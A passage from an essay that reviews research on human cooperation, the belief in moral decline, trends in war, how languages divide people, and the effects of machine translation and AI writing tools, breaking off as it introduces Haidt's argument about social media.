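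The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner, or a person of unstated nationality. People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average effect was 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but differences between individuals were much larger than differences between countries. Neither good institutions nor religiosity predicted how much a country's people favoured compatriots. They favoured compatriots just as much when their choices would stay private, which counts against the idea that they were only protecting their reputations.

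Most players made these choices about imaginary money. In Brazil, India and Poland, Romano and colleagues paid a randomly chosen part of the sample real money and found no difference, so the use of imaginary money is less of a concern.

An effect of 0.22 probably amounts to less than one unit out of the ten, when people gave about four on average. The favouritism is real and nearly universal, but in games like these it is modest. People who knew only a foreigner's nationality still gave away a large part of their money, so this experiment does not support the group claim that people cooperate *mainly* within groups.

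### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

A player who gives less to foreigners may dislike foreigners or just like compatriots more. The partners of unstated nationality help to separate the two motives, because dislike should make people treat a known foreigner worse than an unknown person. Romano and colleagues found that dislike did not explain the pattern, and Balliet, Wu and De Dreu had reached the same conclusion from the earlier experiments.

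But the game gave players no way to attack a foreigner. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed one that did. Two teams of three played against each other, and each player could keep some money or spend it in either of two ways. One helped the player's own team, and the other helped it equally but also took money from the rival team. Most players who spent anything chose the option that did not hurt the rival team. In later experiments, players who generally cared about others favoured their own group only if outsiders did not suffer for it, while more selfish players did not seem to mind.

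This is encouraging, but real disputes seldom include such a clearly harmless option. A government that buys missiles to protect its own people also frightens its neighbours, even if it has no hostility towards them. In such cases, people who merely prefer their own side can do outsiders as much harm as people who hate them.

### A game with four players

The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players each receive $20. Each may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among them. Each dollar contributed returns $1.60 to the group but only 40 cents to the person who contributed it.

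| What the players do | Each contributor ends with | Each player who keeps everything ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | $32 | – |
| Three contribute and one keeps everything | $24 | $44 |
| Nobody contributes | – | $20 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns $12 more by keeping the $20 than by contributing it. Yet if all four reason this way, they each finish with $20 instead of $32. When people play such a game repeatedly, they typically contribute about half their money at first and less as the rounds pass. Many are willing to cooperate if others do, but stop when they notice someone taking advantage.

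### What talk and punishment change

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published a closely related experiment in 1992. Eight players drew on a shared resource, as fishing crews do with a stock of fish, and lost most of its value if they all took too much. In some sessions they could talk, and in others they could pay a fee to fine one another. The table gives their earnings as a share of the most the group could have earned.

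| Conditions | Before the cost of fines and fees | After it |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines but no talk | 37% | 9% |
| Repeated talk but no fines | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, in which the players chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking more than tripled the players' earnings, even though nothing they said was binding and a strict economic theory would predict no difference. When players could fine each other but not talk, they ended up worse off than when they could do neither, because they spent so much on punishing each other. The groups that agreed on their own system of fines hardly needed to use it.

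This is the best experimental support for the idea that Babel's builders lost something essential when they lost their common speech. It also supports treating institutional wisdom as separate from individual character, since the same sort of people earned 9 per cent or 90 per cent under different rules.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found a bigger benefit from punishment in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), using the four-player game above. After each round, a player could spend one unit to take three from another player. If the three contributors in the example each spent $2 to punish the one who kept everything, that player would lose $18 and end with $26, less than the $32 he would have had by contributing. In the last round, nearly four-fifths of the players contributed at least three-quarters of their money when punishment was allowed, while about three-quarters contributed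 a quarter or less when it was not.

The punishers end with $22 instead of $24, and because Fehr and Gächter mixed the groups after every round, they would never meet the culprit again. Punishing therefore benefits strangers, and anyone who leaves it to others keeps the $2, so it is surprising that so many people punish.

Punishment can also fall on the wrong people. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated the game with fixed groups of students in 16 cities. In Boston and Copenhagen, players mostly punished those who gave little, and contributions rose to around 18 units out of 20. In Athens and Muscat, many players also punished those who had given more than they did, perhaps in revenge for an earlier fine or because they resented looking bad by comparison. Contributions in Athens stayed below 6 units. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*,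 note that punishment of high contributors was most pronounced in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. A treaty that lets members punish one another could go wrong in the same way if they do not already agree on what counts as cheating.

The historical cases fit these results fairly well, since the Montreal Protocol combined years of talk with a trade ban that its members designed, while the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Montreal Protocol also had other advantages.

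### Cooperation that wears out

Most of these experiments last an hour or two. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. They took out shared loans in groups, usually of five, and if a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Each member was tempted to pay a little less and let the others cover the difference. The stakes were far higher than in a laboratory, since a typical borrower owed about a quarter of her expected monthly profit.

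Repayment started high and slipped month by month. It recovered when a group qualified for a new loan and the lender's staff reminded the members of their duties, although the people and the rules were almost unchanged. Among groups that took another loan, the share of the scheduled payment made on time fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month and rose by 4.2 points at the start of each new loan. After each new loan began, it fell faster than before. Borrowers told interviewers that they had become "tired of paying". The pattern held even among the 197 groups that did well enough to receive five loans.

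This complicates the division claim. The borrowers had chosen one another, and no new technology came between them, yet their cooperation still decayed. If partners drift apart after a new machine arrives, an investigator has to ask whether they would have done so anyway. The recoveries may also be relevant to treaties, which governments often sign with ceremony and then leave alone. They suggest that regular conferences where members renew their promises may be more useful than they seemed, though Sabin and colleagues studied small loans, and a diplomat's motives may be quite different.

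### A loss that everyone shares

In the public-goods game, people who fail to cooperate only miss a gain. A dangerous technology is more like a game in which they lose what they already have. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed such a game in 2008 to imitate climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reports a later experiment using the version with the highest risk of loss, describes the rules. Six players each received €40 and had ten rounds to collect €120 between them. In each round a player could give nothing, €2 or €4. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost everything with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version, and they knew the probability from the start.

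A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20. At a 90 per cent risk, a player who gives nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep only €4, so everyone is much better off if the group succeeds. Even so, only half of Milinski's groups reached the target at that risk. At 50 per cent, where giving a fair share and giving nothing are worth the same on average, one group in ten succeeded. At 10 per cent none did, which was sensible, since avoiding an expected loss of €4 would have cost each player €20.

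The failures at 90 per cent are alarming because the players had almost every advantage. They knew the target, the odds and the deadline, they had no enemies, and nobody could profit from the disaster. The groups that failed often came close. Players had waited for others to make up the shortfall, and by the time they saw that nobody would, they could no longer give enough.

The later experiment also gave some players €60 and others €20. The poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than the richer ones, sometimes twice as large. Talk also helped in this kind of game. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, an experiment from 2020, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even across cultures. Talking had no effect on committed free riders, but it helped by keeping cooperative players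 from giving up when the group fell behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they needed to collect. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied groups that lacked this knowledge. They found that groups almost always avoided a dangerous threshold if they knew where it was, and that uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain.

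An invented example shows why. Ten players each stand to lose $20 unless the group collects $100. If nine have given $10 each, the tenth can save $20 by giving the last $10, and will do so out of self-interest. Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from $50 to $150. Once the total is in that range, another dollar lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth $2 to the group but only 20 cents to the person who pays, so a selfish player stops giving. Uncertainty about the threshold thus puts the players back in the public-goods game, whereas a known threshold requires them only to trust one another to do what is already in their interest.

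Whether giving pays depends on the width of the range. If the range is $W wide, each dollar given lowers the chance of disaster by 1/W and is worth $20/W to the giver, so giving pays if W is less than 20. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested groups on both sides of such a dividing line, and the groups' behaviour changed sharply around it, as the theory predicted. More accurate science could therefore rescue an agreement without making anyone kinder, but it would achieve very little unless it narrowed the range enough to cross the line.

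Players in these experiments can usually propose a target and pledge an amount before they pay. Proposals, pledges and payments match closely when players know the threshold, but when they don't, they pledge less than they propose and pay less than they pledge, a pattern familiar from international negotiations.

These are probably the experiments closest to the problem of a dangerous technology, because the builders of a new technology seldom know how far they can safely go. They support part of the harm claim, since people who fail to act together lose more. But the players understand each other perfectly and don't belong to rival groups, so the group claim doesn't help explain why they fail.

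### Cooperation among strangers since 1956

If technology had been eroding people's readiness to cooperate, people should have cooperated less in these games over the decades. *Did cooperation among strangers decline in the United States?* (2022), by Mingliang Yuan, Giuliana Spadaro and others, covers 511 studies in which American strangers played such games between 1956 and 2017, with 63,342 participants in all. The researchers expected that cooperation might have declined, but found that it had risen slightly.

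*Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found a steeper rise in cooperation across 254 studies from 1999 to 2019, when China's cities grew enormously and most of its people went online. A summary in Silicon Canals gives the increases as 21 per cent for the United States and 36 per cent for China, but it is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative changes.

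The participants were mostly students, and since 1956 the student population has come to include more women and people from a wider range of families. Researchers have changed their methods too. The trend's cause is also harder to establish than the trend itself. In America, cooperation was higher some years after rises in wealth, in the share of people living in cities, in the share living alone and, surprisingly, in income inequality. In VU Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years*, Paul van Lange, one of the researchers, suggests that people who depend on strangers every day gradually learn to treat them well. That is plausible, but many other things rose over the same decades and could also explain the trend.

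A comparison of countries supports the same conclusion. Andre and colleagues offered more than 50,000 people in 125 countries a choice between taking money and helping to trigger a donation to a climate charity. The donation depended on a stranger in the same country also choosing to help. Worldwide, 69 per cent cooperated, and national rates ranged from 28 to 92 per cent. People in richer countries cooperated more, and the correlation with income per head was 0.62, which is strong for this kind of data. Wealth may make people cooperative, cooperation may make them wealthy, or good courts may contribute to both. But strangers plainly do not cooperate less in the countries with the most technology.

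Willingness to share a few dollars is only a small part of moral wisdom. It shows something about people's readiness to act well, but almost nothing about their ability to judge which technologies are worth having. The evidence counts against the claim that wisdom is shrinking, which is a stronger claim than that it grows too slowly.

### The belief that people are getting worse

Most people believe that cooperation is shrinking. Liu, Spadaro and colleagues (2026), in *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China*, asked 628 Americans and 449 Chinese to estimate how many people would have cooperated in a game in various years from 1960 onwards, and paid them a bonus for accuracy. In both countries, people's estimates fell over time, while the experiments show that cooperation rose. Respondents mostly blamed declining trust, and Americans were more likely than Chinese respondents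 to blame social media.

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, showed that this pessimism is old and widespread. They examined 177 questions about whether people were becoming less honest, kind or moral, taken from surveys of Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined, and respondents were as likely to say so in 1949 as in 2019. Majorities in 59 other countries usually agreed. When asked about particular years, people dated the start of the decline to around their own birth.

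Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at 107 survey questions about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. More than four million Americans had answered these questions between 1965 and 2020. If morality had been falling for decades, the answers should have become more negative, but they barely changed. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the past looks better because people hear more bad news than good about strangers, while bad memories fade faster than good ones.

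The 0.3 per cent figure is less conclusive than it sounds. The share of Americans who tell the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted fell from about 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018. Most people would call that a serious decline, but individual answers differ so much that a steady fall of this size would explain only about half of one per cent of the variation. The study is good evidence against a moral collapse. It cannot rule out a gradual decline on some questions, although a second statistical analysis also found the changes negligible.

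The fall in trust still matters for fragmentation. Americans seem to cooperate with strangers slightly more than they used to but trust them less. That distrust could be dangerous in itself, as it is for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Complaints that wisdom is vanishing may do some similar harm, since people who believe them have less reason to cooperate.

### Whether war has declined

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* makes the most ambitious case for moral improvement. Pinker collected evidence that nearly every kind of violence has fallen over the centuries. England's annual homicide rate dropped from perhaps 20 per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about one. Few critics dispute the figures for murder, judicial torture or slavery, but many dispute his claims about war, especially about the period since 1945, in which the great powers have not fought one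 another directly.

They object that a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, so an average over any period depends on whether it includes one of them. Suppose that 99 wars kill 10,000 people each and the hundredth kills 50 million. The average is about 510,000 deaths per war, but the average for the first 99 is only 10,000. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) analysed wars over the past two thousand years and found this pattern in an extreme form. They concluded that the gaps between the largest wars are so long and irregular that seventy years without one is no sign of a trend.

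Aaron Clauset (2018) came to a similar conclusion after studying the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could distinguish it from good luck. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller asked how often states used force against one another when they had the opportunity. By his measure, they did so more often during the Cold War than before it, and less often after it ended. He found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into very deadly ones.

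Pinker had discussed the uneven size of wars at length in his book, and he replied that he had never promised that peace would last. Besides citing death counts, he points out that conquest has become rarer, many countries have given up conscription, and educated people no longer praise war as good for a nation's character. This is a reasonable reply, since changes in law and attitude could be real even if the death figures cannot prove them. But it means accepting that the strongest evidence for a decline in great wars comes from such changes rather than from the number of great wars.

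Recent figures don't clearly favor either side. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since its records began in 1946. About 129,000 people died in battle that year, or 1.6 per 100,000 people worldwide. That is several times the rate of the mid-2000s but fairly low by the standards of the twentieth century. In the worst year of the Korean War, the rate was above 20.

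The critics' point about large wars matters more to the claim that wisdom lags behind technology than the trend in small wars does. Governments could fight less often than they used to and still be in greater danger if better weapons have raised the number of people who would die in the worst war.

### From small games to treaties

Treaty negotiators can talk for years, write detailed rules and consult scientists, which should make cooperation easier for them than for players in an experiment. But they also act on behalf of others, which can make it harder. Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) pooled experiments that compared individuals with groups playing the same game, and found that groups were considerably more competitive. People in a group expect the other group to cheat, and they can excuse their own greed as loyalty. Experiments on individuals may therefore understate how hard it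 is for governments or companies to cooperate.

The borrowers in Sierra Leone behaved much as students do, even with a quarter of their monthly profits at risk, so small stakes are less of a problem than they may seem. But nobody can run an experiment in which millions of people might die. If fear makes people think more carefully, laboratory results may be too pessimistic about cooperation, though the near-misses since 1945 suggest that fear can also make people act in haste.

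Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters because the risk also depends on how many people can cause one. Suppose that ten laboratories can make a dangerous organism, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking an agreement not to. The chance that at least one breaks it is about 18 per cent. A generation later, each laboratory's chance has halved to 1 per cent, but the method has become cheap enough for a hundred laboratories to use. The chance of at least one breach is now about 63 per cent, even though a survey of the laboratories would correctly find that their conduct had improved.

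## Whether different languages divide people

The physicist Mark Gubrud thinks most of humanity's problems come from a single one, which he calls "the Babel problem". In *Babel and Beyond*, his entry in a 2014 essay contest on how humanity should steer the future, he argues that people could deal with their other challenges easily enough if they could communicate, pool their knowledge and act as one community. Gubrud is an atheist who admires the biblical story but rejects its moral, because he would like people to build great towers. He tentatively hopes that AI could help if ordinary users control it and can ask it their own questions.

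Gubrud's Babel problem includes impatience and arrogance as well as the lack of a common language, and it affects even people who grew up on the same street. He told one reader that conflicting interests divide people less than they suppose. The public-goods game is some evidence against this view, since its players understand one another perfectly and many still keep their money. Robin Hanson raised a different objection on the contest's forum. He had spent 25 years promoting prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the odds serve as a forecast, and had found little demand for accurate answers, because people hold beliefs for many other reasons. "We have babel because that's mostly what people want," he wrote. Gubrud agreed that people might balk at an AI that told them unwelcome truths, though he thought some would want to hear them.

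Whether different languages divide people is a narrower question and easier to test, but cause and effect are easy to confuse. Language differences may cause division, as in Genesis, but they may also result from it. If two villages quarrel over a well and stop visiting each other, they may speak differently after several generations, and a traveller who arrives then may blame the quarrel on the languages.

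### Quarrels that change a language

Roberts's *An experimental study of social selection and frequency of interaction* used a computer game to test whether rivalry makes people speak differently. His thesis, *Cooperation, social selection, and language change*, describes the rules. Players traded resources by typing messages in an invented "alien language", and did not learn who their partner was until the round ended. Each point a player gave away was worth two to the partner. In one version all the players were on the same side, so giving always helped the team. In another they were on rival teams, so giving ten points to a teammate left the team ten points better off, but if the partner was an opponent, the team lost ten points and its rivals gained twenty. Players therefore had a good reason to look for clues in their partner's wording about which team the partner was on.

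The alien language split into dialects only when the teams competed and teammates also met often enough. Some linguists argue that dialects form without any motive, because people unconsciously copy whoever they talk to most. Roberts found that such copying was not enough over a short period, but it may well be enough over centuries. Icelandic and Norwegian, for example, did not need a conflict between their speakers to diverge.

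Governments sometimes do deliberately what Roberts's players did. Serbs and Croats understand each other easily, and Yugoslavia treated their speech as one language. After the country broke up in war in the 1990s, Croatian officials promoted words that Serbs did not use. In 1999 a Serbian film was shown in Croatian cinemas with Croatian subtitles, and audiences laughed at them. Conflict also preceded the change in Ukraine, where many people who grew up speaking Russian have switched to Ukrainian since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

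In *Languages Evolve in Punctuational Bursts* (2008), Atkinson, Meade and colleagues looked for the same effect over thousands of years. They used family trees of languages, in which each fork marks one language splitting into two. Suppose two languages descend from one spoken 3,000 years ago, the first through eight forks and the second through two. If speakers replace one basic word per century and forks make no difference, 30 words will have changed in each language. If each fork adds one replacement, the totals will be 38 and 32. So if languages with more forks behind them have changed more, that suggests bursts of change at the forks.

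Atkinson and colleagues found this pattern in all three large families they studied. They attributed 31 per cent of the differences in basic vocabulary among Bantu languages to the bursts, compared with 21 per cent among Indo-European languages and 9.5 per cent among Austronesian ones. Jäger (2018), in *Global-scale phylogenetic linguistic inference from lexical resources*, extended the test to 43 families, using a computer instead of experts to judge which words were related. He found the pattern in the seven largest families and no significant opposite pattern in any family. Many of the others contain a few dozen languages or fewer, too few for a sensitive test. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, used a newer method that estimates the tree and the bursts together, and put the Indo-European figure at 24 per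 cent.

These bursts are real but fairly small. According to *Clocks with bursts*, which covers four large language families, each burst adds about as much change as a century of separate development. Most of the differences between two languages that split 2,000 years ago therefore developed after the initial burst.

A family tree also cannot show why people began to speak differently. Atkinson and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is group identity, and their example is the American dictionary-maker Noah Webster, who wrote in 1789 that "our honor requires us to have a system of our own". The other is that a small group of founders may change a language by accident, for example because none of them happens to use a certain word. The bursts accounted for about 33 per cent of the differences among Polynesian languages, the highest figure in the study. Polynesians spread by settling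 one remote island after another, so they probably had little need to distinguish themselves from hostile neighbours. Douglas and colleagues add that a change in language may sometimes cause a group to split. Division can therefore make languages differ, but nobody knows how often hostility was the reason.

### Accents and insiders

The Bible has another story about language and division, in which the two sides understand each other. In Judges 12, the men of Gilead hold the crossings of the Jordan against the defeated Ephraimites and order anyone who wants to cross to say "Shibboleth". Ephraimites say "Sibboleth", and the guards kill them. The difference of one consonant doesn't prevent conversation, but it is enough to identify the enemy.

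Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke quote this story in *The native language of social cognition* (2007) and trace the tendency behind it to infancy. They showed films of two women, one speaking English and the other Spanish, to 24 babies aged about six months from English-speaking homes. When the women then appeared side by side in silence, the babies spent 61 per cent of the time looking at the one who had spoken English. A preference for one woman's face could not explain this result, because the women were bilingual and swapped languages for different babies.

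Kinzler and Spelke (2011) concede that babies may look at a familiar kind of speaker because she is easier to take in, rather than because they like her. The experiments with older children are better evidence of liking. Ten-month-olds in Boston and Paris watched an English speaker and a French speaker silently hold out identical toys, which then appeared on the table in front of them. The Boston babies reached more often for the English speaker's toy and the Paris babies for the French speaker's. Five-year-olds in Boston looked at photographs of children, heard their voices and chose whom they would like as a friend. They preferred English speakers to French speakers, and they preferred an American accent to a French accent just as strongly. Other children of the same age answered 87 per cent of questions about the accented speech correctly, so difficulty understanding the accent does not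 explain the preference.

Only eight children took part in each of the friendship experiments, but later work supports the main finding. Across 131 results from 2,680 infants and children, there was a clear preference for native speakers, and it was more than twice as strong when the alternative was a foreign accent as when it was a foreign language. Bilingual children showed the preference as much as other children did. Difficulty with conversation doesn't seem to explain it, since a foreign language would then put children off more than a foreign accent.

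This supports the part of the group claim that says language helps to mark groups, but gives less support to the idea that people cooperate *mainly* within those groups. The children had only a face and a voice to go on and had to choose one playmate over another, so a child who picked the familiar voice might also play happily with the other child. Kinzler and colleagues describe the path from babies' preferences to adults' conflicts as possibly "long and circuitous".

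### Counting languages and counting wars

If different languages cause serious division, countries with many languages should have more civil wars. Researchers usually measure a country's linguistic variety by its fractionalization, the chance that two people picked at random speak different first languages. If half the people speak one language, 30 per cent a second and 20 per cent a third, the chance that two people share a first language is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so fractionalization is 0.62.

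This number can be misleading, because a country of ten small groups scores higher than a country of two equal blocs, even though none of the ten is big enough to dominate the rest. Some economists therefore use an index of polarization. They calculate s² × (1 − s) for each group, where s is the group's share of the population, then add up the results and multiply the total by four. The index reaches its maximum of 1 when two groups each have half the population.

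| Shares of the population | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Ten groups of 10% | 0.90 | 0.36 |

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) studied the civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. After controlling for income per person, they found that countries with more ethnic or religious diversity were no more likely to have a civil war. Poverty, unstable government and mountains where rebels could hide were better predictors. Their main measure of diversity, ethnic fractionalization, came from a Soviet atlas that distinguished peoples largely by language, so the result is also evidence about language.

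The finding has two weaknesses. Fractionalization may be the wrong measure, and economists who used polarization instead did find a link with civil war. Controlling for income could also hide part of the effect. If having many languages makes it harder for a country to build schools and roads, and it stays poor as a result, its languages contribute to war through poverty, which a comparison of equally poor countries would miss. Fearon and Laitin therefore refute the popular idea that variety leads directly to war, but not every version of it.

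Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2012), in *The political economy of linguistic cleavages*, asked which language differences matter. They measured each country's linguistic variety at different depths of a family tree of all 6,912 known languages. In an imaginary country where 40 per cent of people speak German, 30 per cent Dutch and 30 per cent Turkish, fractionalization is 0.66 if every language counts separately. But German and Dutch are closely related, and Turkish belongs to a different family. If only the deepest division counts, the country has two groups, of 70 and 30 per cent, and fractionalization drops to 0.42.

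Deep divisions, which go back thousands of years, were better than shallow ones at predicting civil conflict and how much a government redistributes from rich to poor. Shallow divisions mattered more for economic growth and public services. This pattern is hard to explain if people fight because they cannot talk to each other. English is related to Hindi but not to Turkish, yet someone who speaks only English cannot understand either. Deep divisions probably reflect something else, such as a long separate history or a different religion. The results for growth and services fit a language barrier better, since even closely related languages can make it harder to run a school or a business. So the number of languages in a country may affect its growth and public services more than its risk of civil conflict.

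### Neighbours in Kampala

Statistics on whole countries cannot show why mixed communities often have worse public services. In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (2007), James Habyarimana and three colleagues tested three explanations separately with 300 people from a poor district of Kampala, the capital of Uganda. The district's residents came from many ethnic groups, most with their own language.

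The researchers found no sign that members of a group agreed more with one another than with neighbours from other groups about which local services mattered most, such as drainage or protection from crime. People also gave no more money to their own group than to others when nobody could tell who had given it.

People from the same group may work together more easily because they communicate better. Researchers gave pairs of players practical puzzles to solve together and found only weak evidence that pairs from the same group did better.

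The third explanation was that people can hold members of their own group to account. When recipients could see who was giving, the players who had been selfish in private became more generous, but only towards their own group. The researchers also asked some players to find a particular person in the area within a day. They succeeded 43 per cent of the time if the person belonged to their own group and 28 per cent if not. People who are easier to find are also easier to shame if they don't pay their share of a new drain.

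These neighbours therefore behaved as if they expected cooperation and consequences only within their group. This suggests a council or court that can reach everyone, which takes institutional wisdom but doesn't require people to change how they feel about each other. Most people in Kampala can manage in Luganda or English, so the puzzle test shows that different mother tongues do little harm when people share another language, but it can't show what happens when they share none. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's players more than tripled their earnings by talking, so people who could not talk to each other might lose a great deal.

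### One language at war, four at peace

Nearly all Somalis speak Somali, but their state collapsed into civil war in 1991. Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda also share a language, Kinyarwanda, and in 1994 Hutu extremists organised the murder of at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days. The shared language helped the organisers, who urged people on by radio. David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the main extremist station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and estimated that its broadcasts caused about a tenth of the participation in the violence. In verse 6, God worries about this power of a common language.

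Switzerland has four national languages and has been at peace for more than 170 years. Its last civil war, in 1847, set Catholic cantons against mostly Protestant ones and killed about a hundred people. Both sides of the religious divide included German speakers and French speakers, so the country was not split along the same lines by religion and language. The cantons also decide most language questions for themselves, which leaves less to dispute at the national level.

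Belgium lies somewhere in between. Its Dutch and French speakers have separate political parties and rarely vote for each other's candidates. In 1968 a language dispute split the Catholic University of Leuven in two, and the librarians divided many of the books by odd and even shelf numbers. The country is clearly fragmented, but Belgians have not gone to war over language.

Language was part of the reason Sri Lanka went to war. In 1956 its parliament made Sinhala the only official language in place of English, so Tamil speakers who wanted government jobs had to learn the majority's language. Tamils understood the law and objected to its effect on their prospects. Some economists call this kind of exclusion linguistic disenfranchisement, a term that *Colonial Legacy, Polarization and Linguistic Disenfranchisement* applies to the Sri Lankan war. Other grievances followed, and the war began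 in 1983 and lasted 26 years.

Somalia and Rwanda show that a common language is not enough to keep the peace, and Switzerland shows that a country with several languages can avoid war. Like the hand-picked technologies, these examples cannot show how often one thing leads to another, because most countries with several languages could stay at peace even if their risk of war were twice the usual. Measuring that risk requires a comparison like Fearon and Laitin's, despite its faults.

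### What cheaper translation does

Machine translation lets researchers see what happens when a language barrier falls and little else changes. In 2014 eBay introduced its own translation system for Spanish-speaking customers in Latin America, which let them search in Spanish and read the translated titles of American listings. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu compared American sales to these countries with sales elsewhere, before and after the change. They estimated that exports rose by 10.9 per cent, although the new system was only moderately better than the one it replaced. The gains were larger for cheap items, for products that vary a lot and for inexperienced buyers, as we would expect if translation made listings easier to understand.

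This is some of the best evidence that different languages keep people apart, because the order of events is clear and eBay, not its customers, chose when to introduce translation. But translation helped people understand each other when they already had a reason to cooperate and an institution to protect them. A woman in Bogotá and a man in Ohio who trade a used camera have no quarrel, and they don't need to trust each other much, since eBay refunds buyers whose goods never arrive.

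About a decade after the First World War, the campaigner Sylvia Pankhurst hoped for much more, imagining a future humanity "speaking a common language, bound by common interests". In an opinion piece that quotes her, Philip Seargant warns that real-time speech translation may divide society instead. The eBay results don't support this fear, though they concern only shopping.

Translation software could still weaken one connection between peoples by giving them less reason to learn each other's languages. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local job markets in the United States. Where more people used Google Translate, employment of translators grew more slowly, and employers advertised fewer jobs that required a foreign language. Someone who spends years learning Japanese usually also learns a good deal about Japan, which a translation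 earpiece does not teach. Nobody has yet measured whether this loss outweighs the benefit of the conversations that translation makes possible between people who would never have studied each other's languages.

The benefits of machine translation are also uneven. After a large expansion in 2024, Google Translate covered about 250 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Speakers of the others must still use a more widely spoken language to be understood, so translation may increase the pressure on them to give up their own.

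### When everyone begins to sound alike

AI can also reduce the variety within a language. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write in English about subjects such as their favourite food or festival, some with suggestions from an AI system and some without. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans', in both style and choice of details. The Indians also saved less effort from them, because they had to correct more of what the system proposed.

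Zhivar Sourati and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025). When they had language models polish people's texts, the texts kept most of their content, but their styles became more alike and revealed less about who had written them. In a 2026 review, Sourati and two colleagues argue that the models may narrow how people reason as well as how they write. The evidence on writing is much stronger than that on reasoning, since a person can accept a suggested phrase without changing her mind.

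The effect may be spreading to speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2025) examined transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes, and found that speakers used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. The researchers cannot tell whether people had picked up the words from ChatGPT or were reading out scripts it had helped to write.

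Leo XIV, who warns against a single digital language, sees all this as a loss, but the research on accents suggests that it might have a benefit. If people favour those who sound like them, software that removes the signs of origin from a job application could help an applicant from Lagos or Glasgow. Some call centres already use programs that change a worker's accent during the call. But an applicant who has to hide where she comes from to get a fair hearing has not been accepted, and her employer will find out where she is from when she starts work.

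Uniform speech may not last, because people who want to tell insiders from outsiders need only a small difference in speech, as Roberts's players did. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta (2025) found that "delve" became rarer in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after people pointed out, in early 2024, that ChatGPT overused it. Less conspicuous words that ChatGPT also favours, such as "significant", kept spreading. Writers had apparently learned which word would suggest they had used ChatGPT.

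## Whether social media divided its users

In 2011 Google Translate became available on almost every smartphone, and Jonathan Haidt suggests calling that the year humanity rebuilt the Tower of Babel. He dates its fall to between 2011 and 2015. In his essay in The Atlantic, he uses the story as a metaphor but also makes claims about cause and effect, and researchers have since tested several of these claims on many thousands of people.

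### Haidt's argument

Haidt holds that strong institutions, shared stories and networks of people who trust one another keep a large and varied democracy together. He thinks early social media did them little harm because people mostly used it to keep up with friends. The trouble began in 2009, when Facebook added a "like" button and Twitter added "Retweet", which let users pass on someone else's post with a click. Facebook soon copied it with "Share". The companies also learned from the clicks what held people's attention, and Facebook wrote algorithms that chose and ordered the posts in a feed to show people more of it. Posts that stirred up anger at an opposing group spread especially well, so people who wanted an audience learned to write them.

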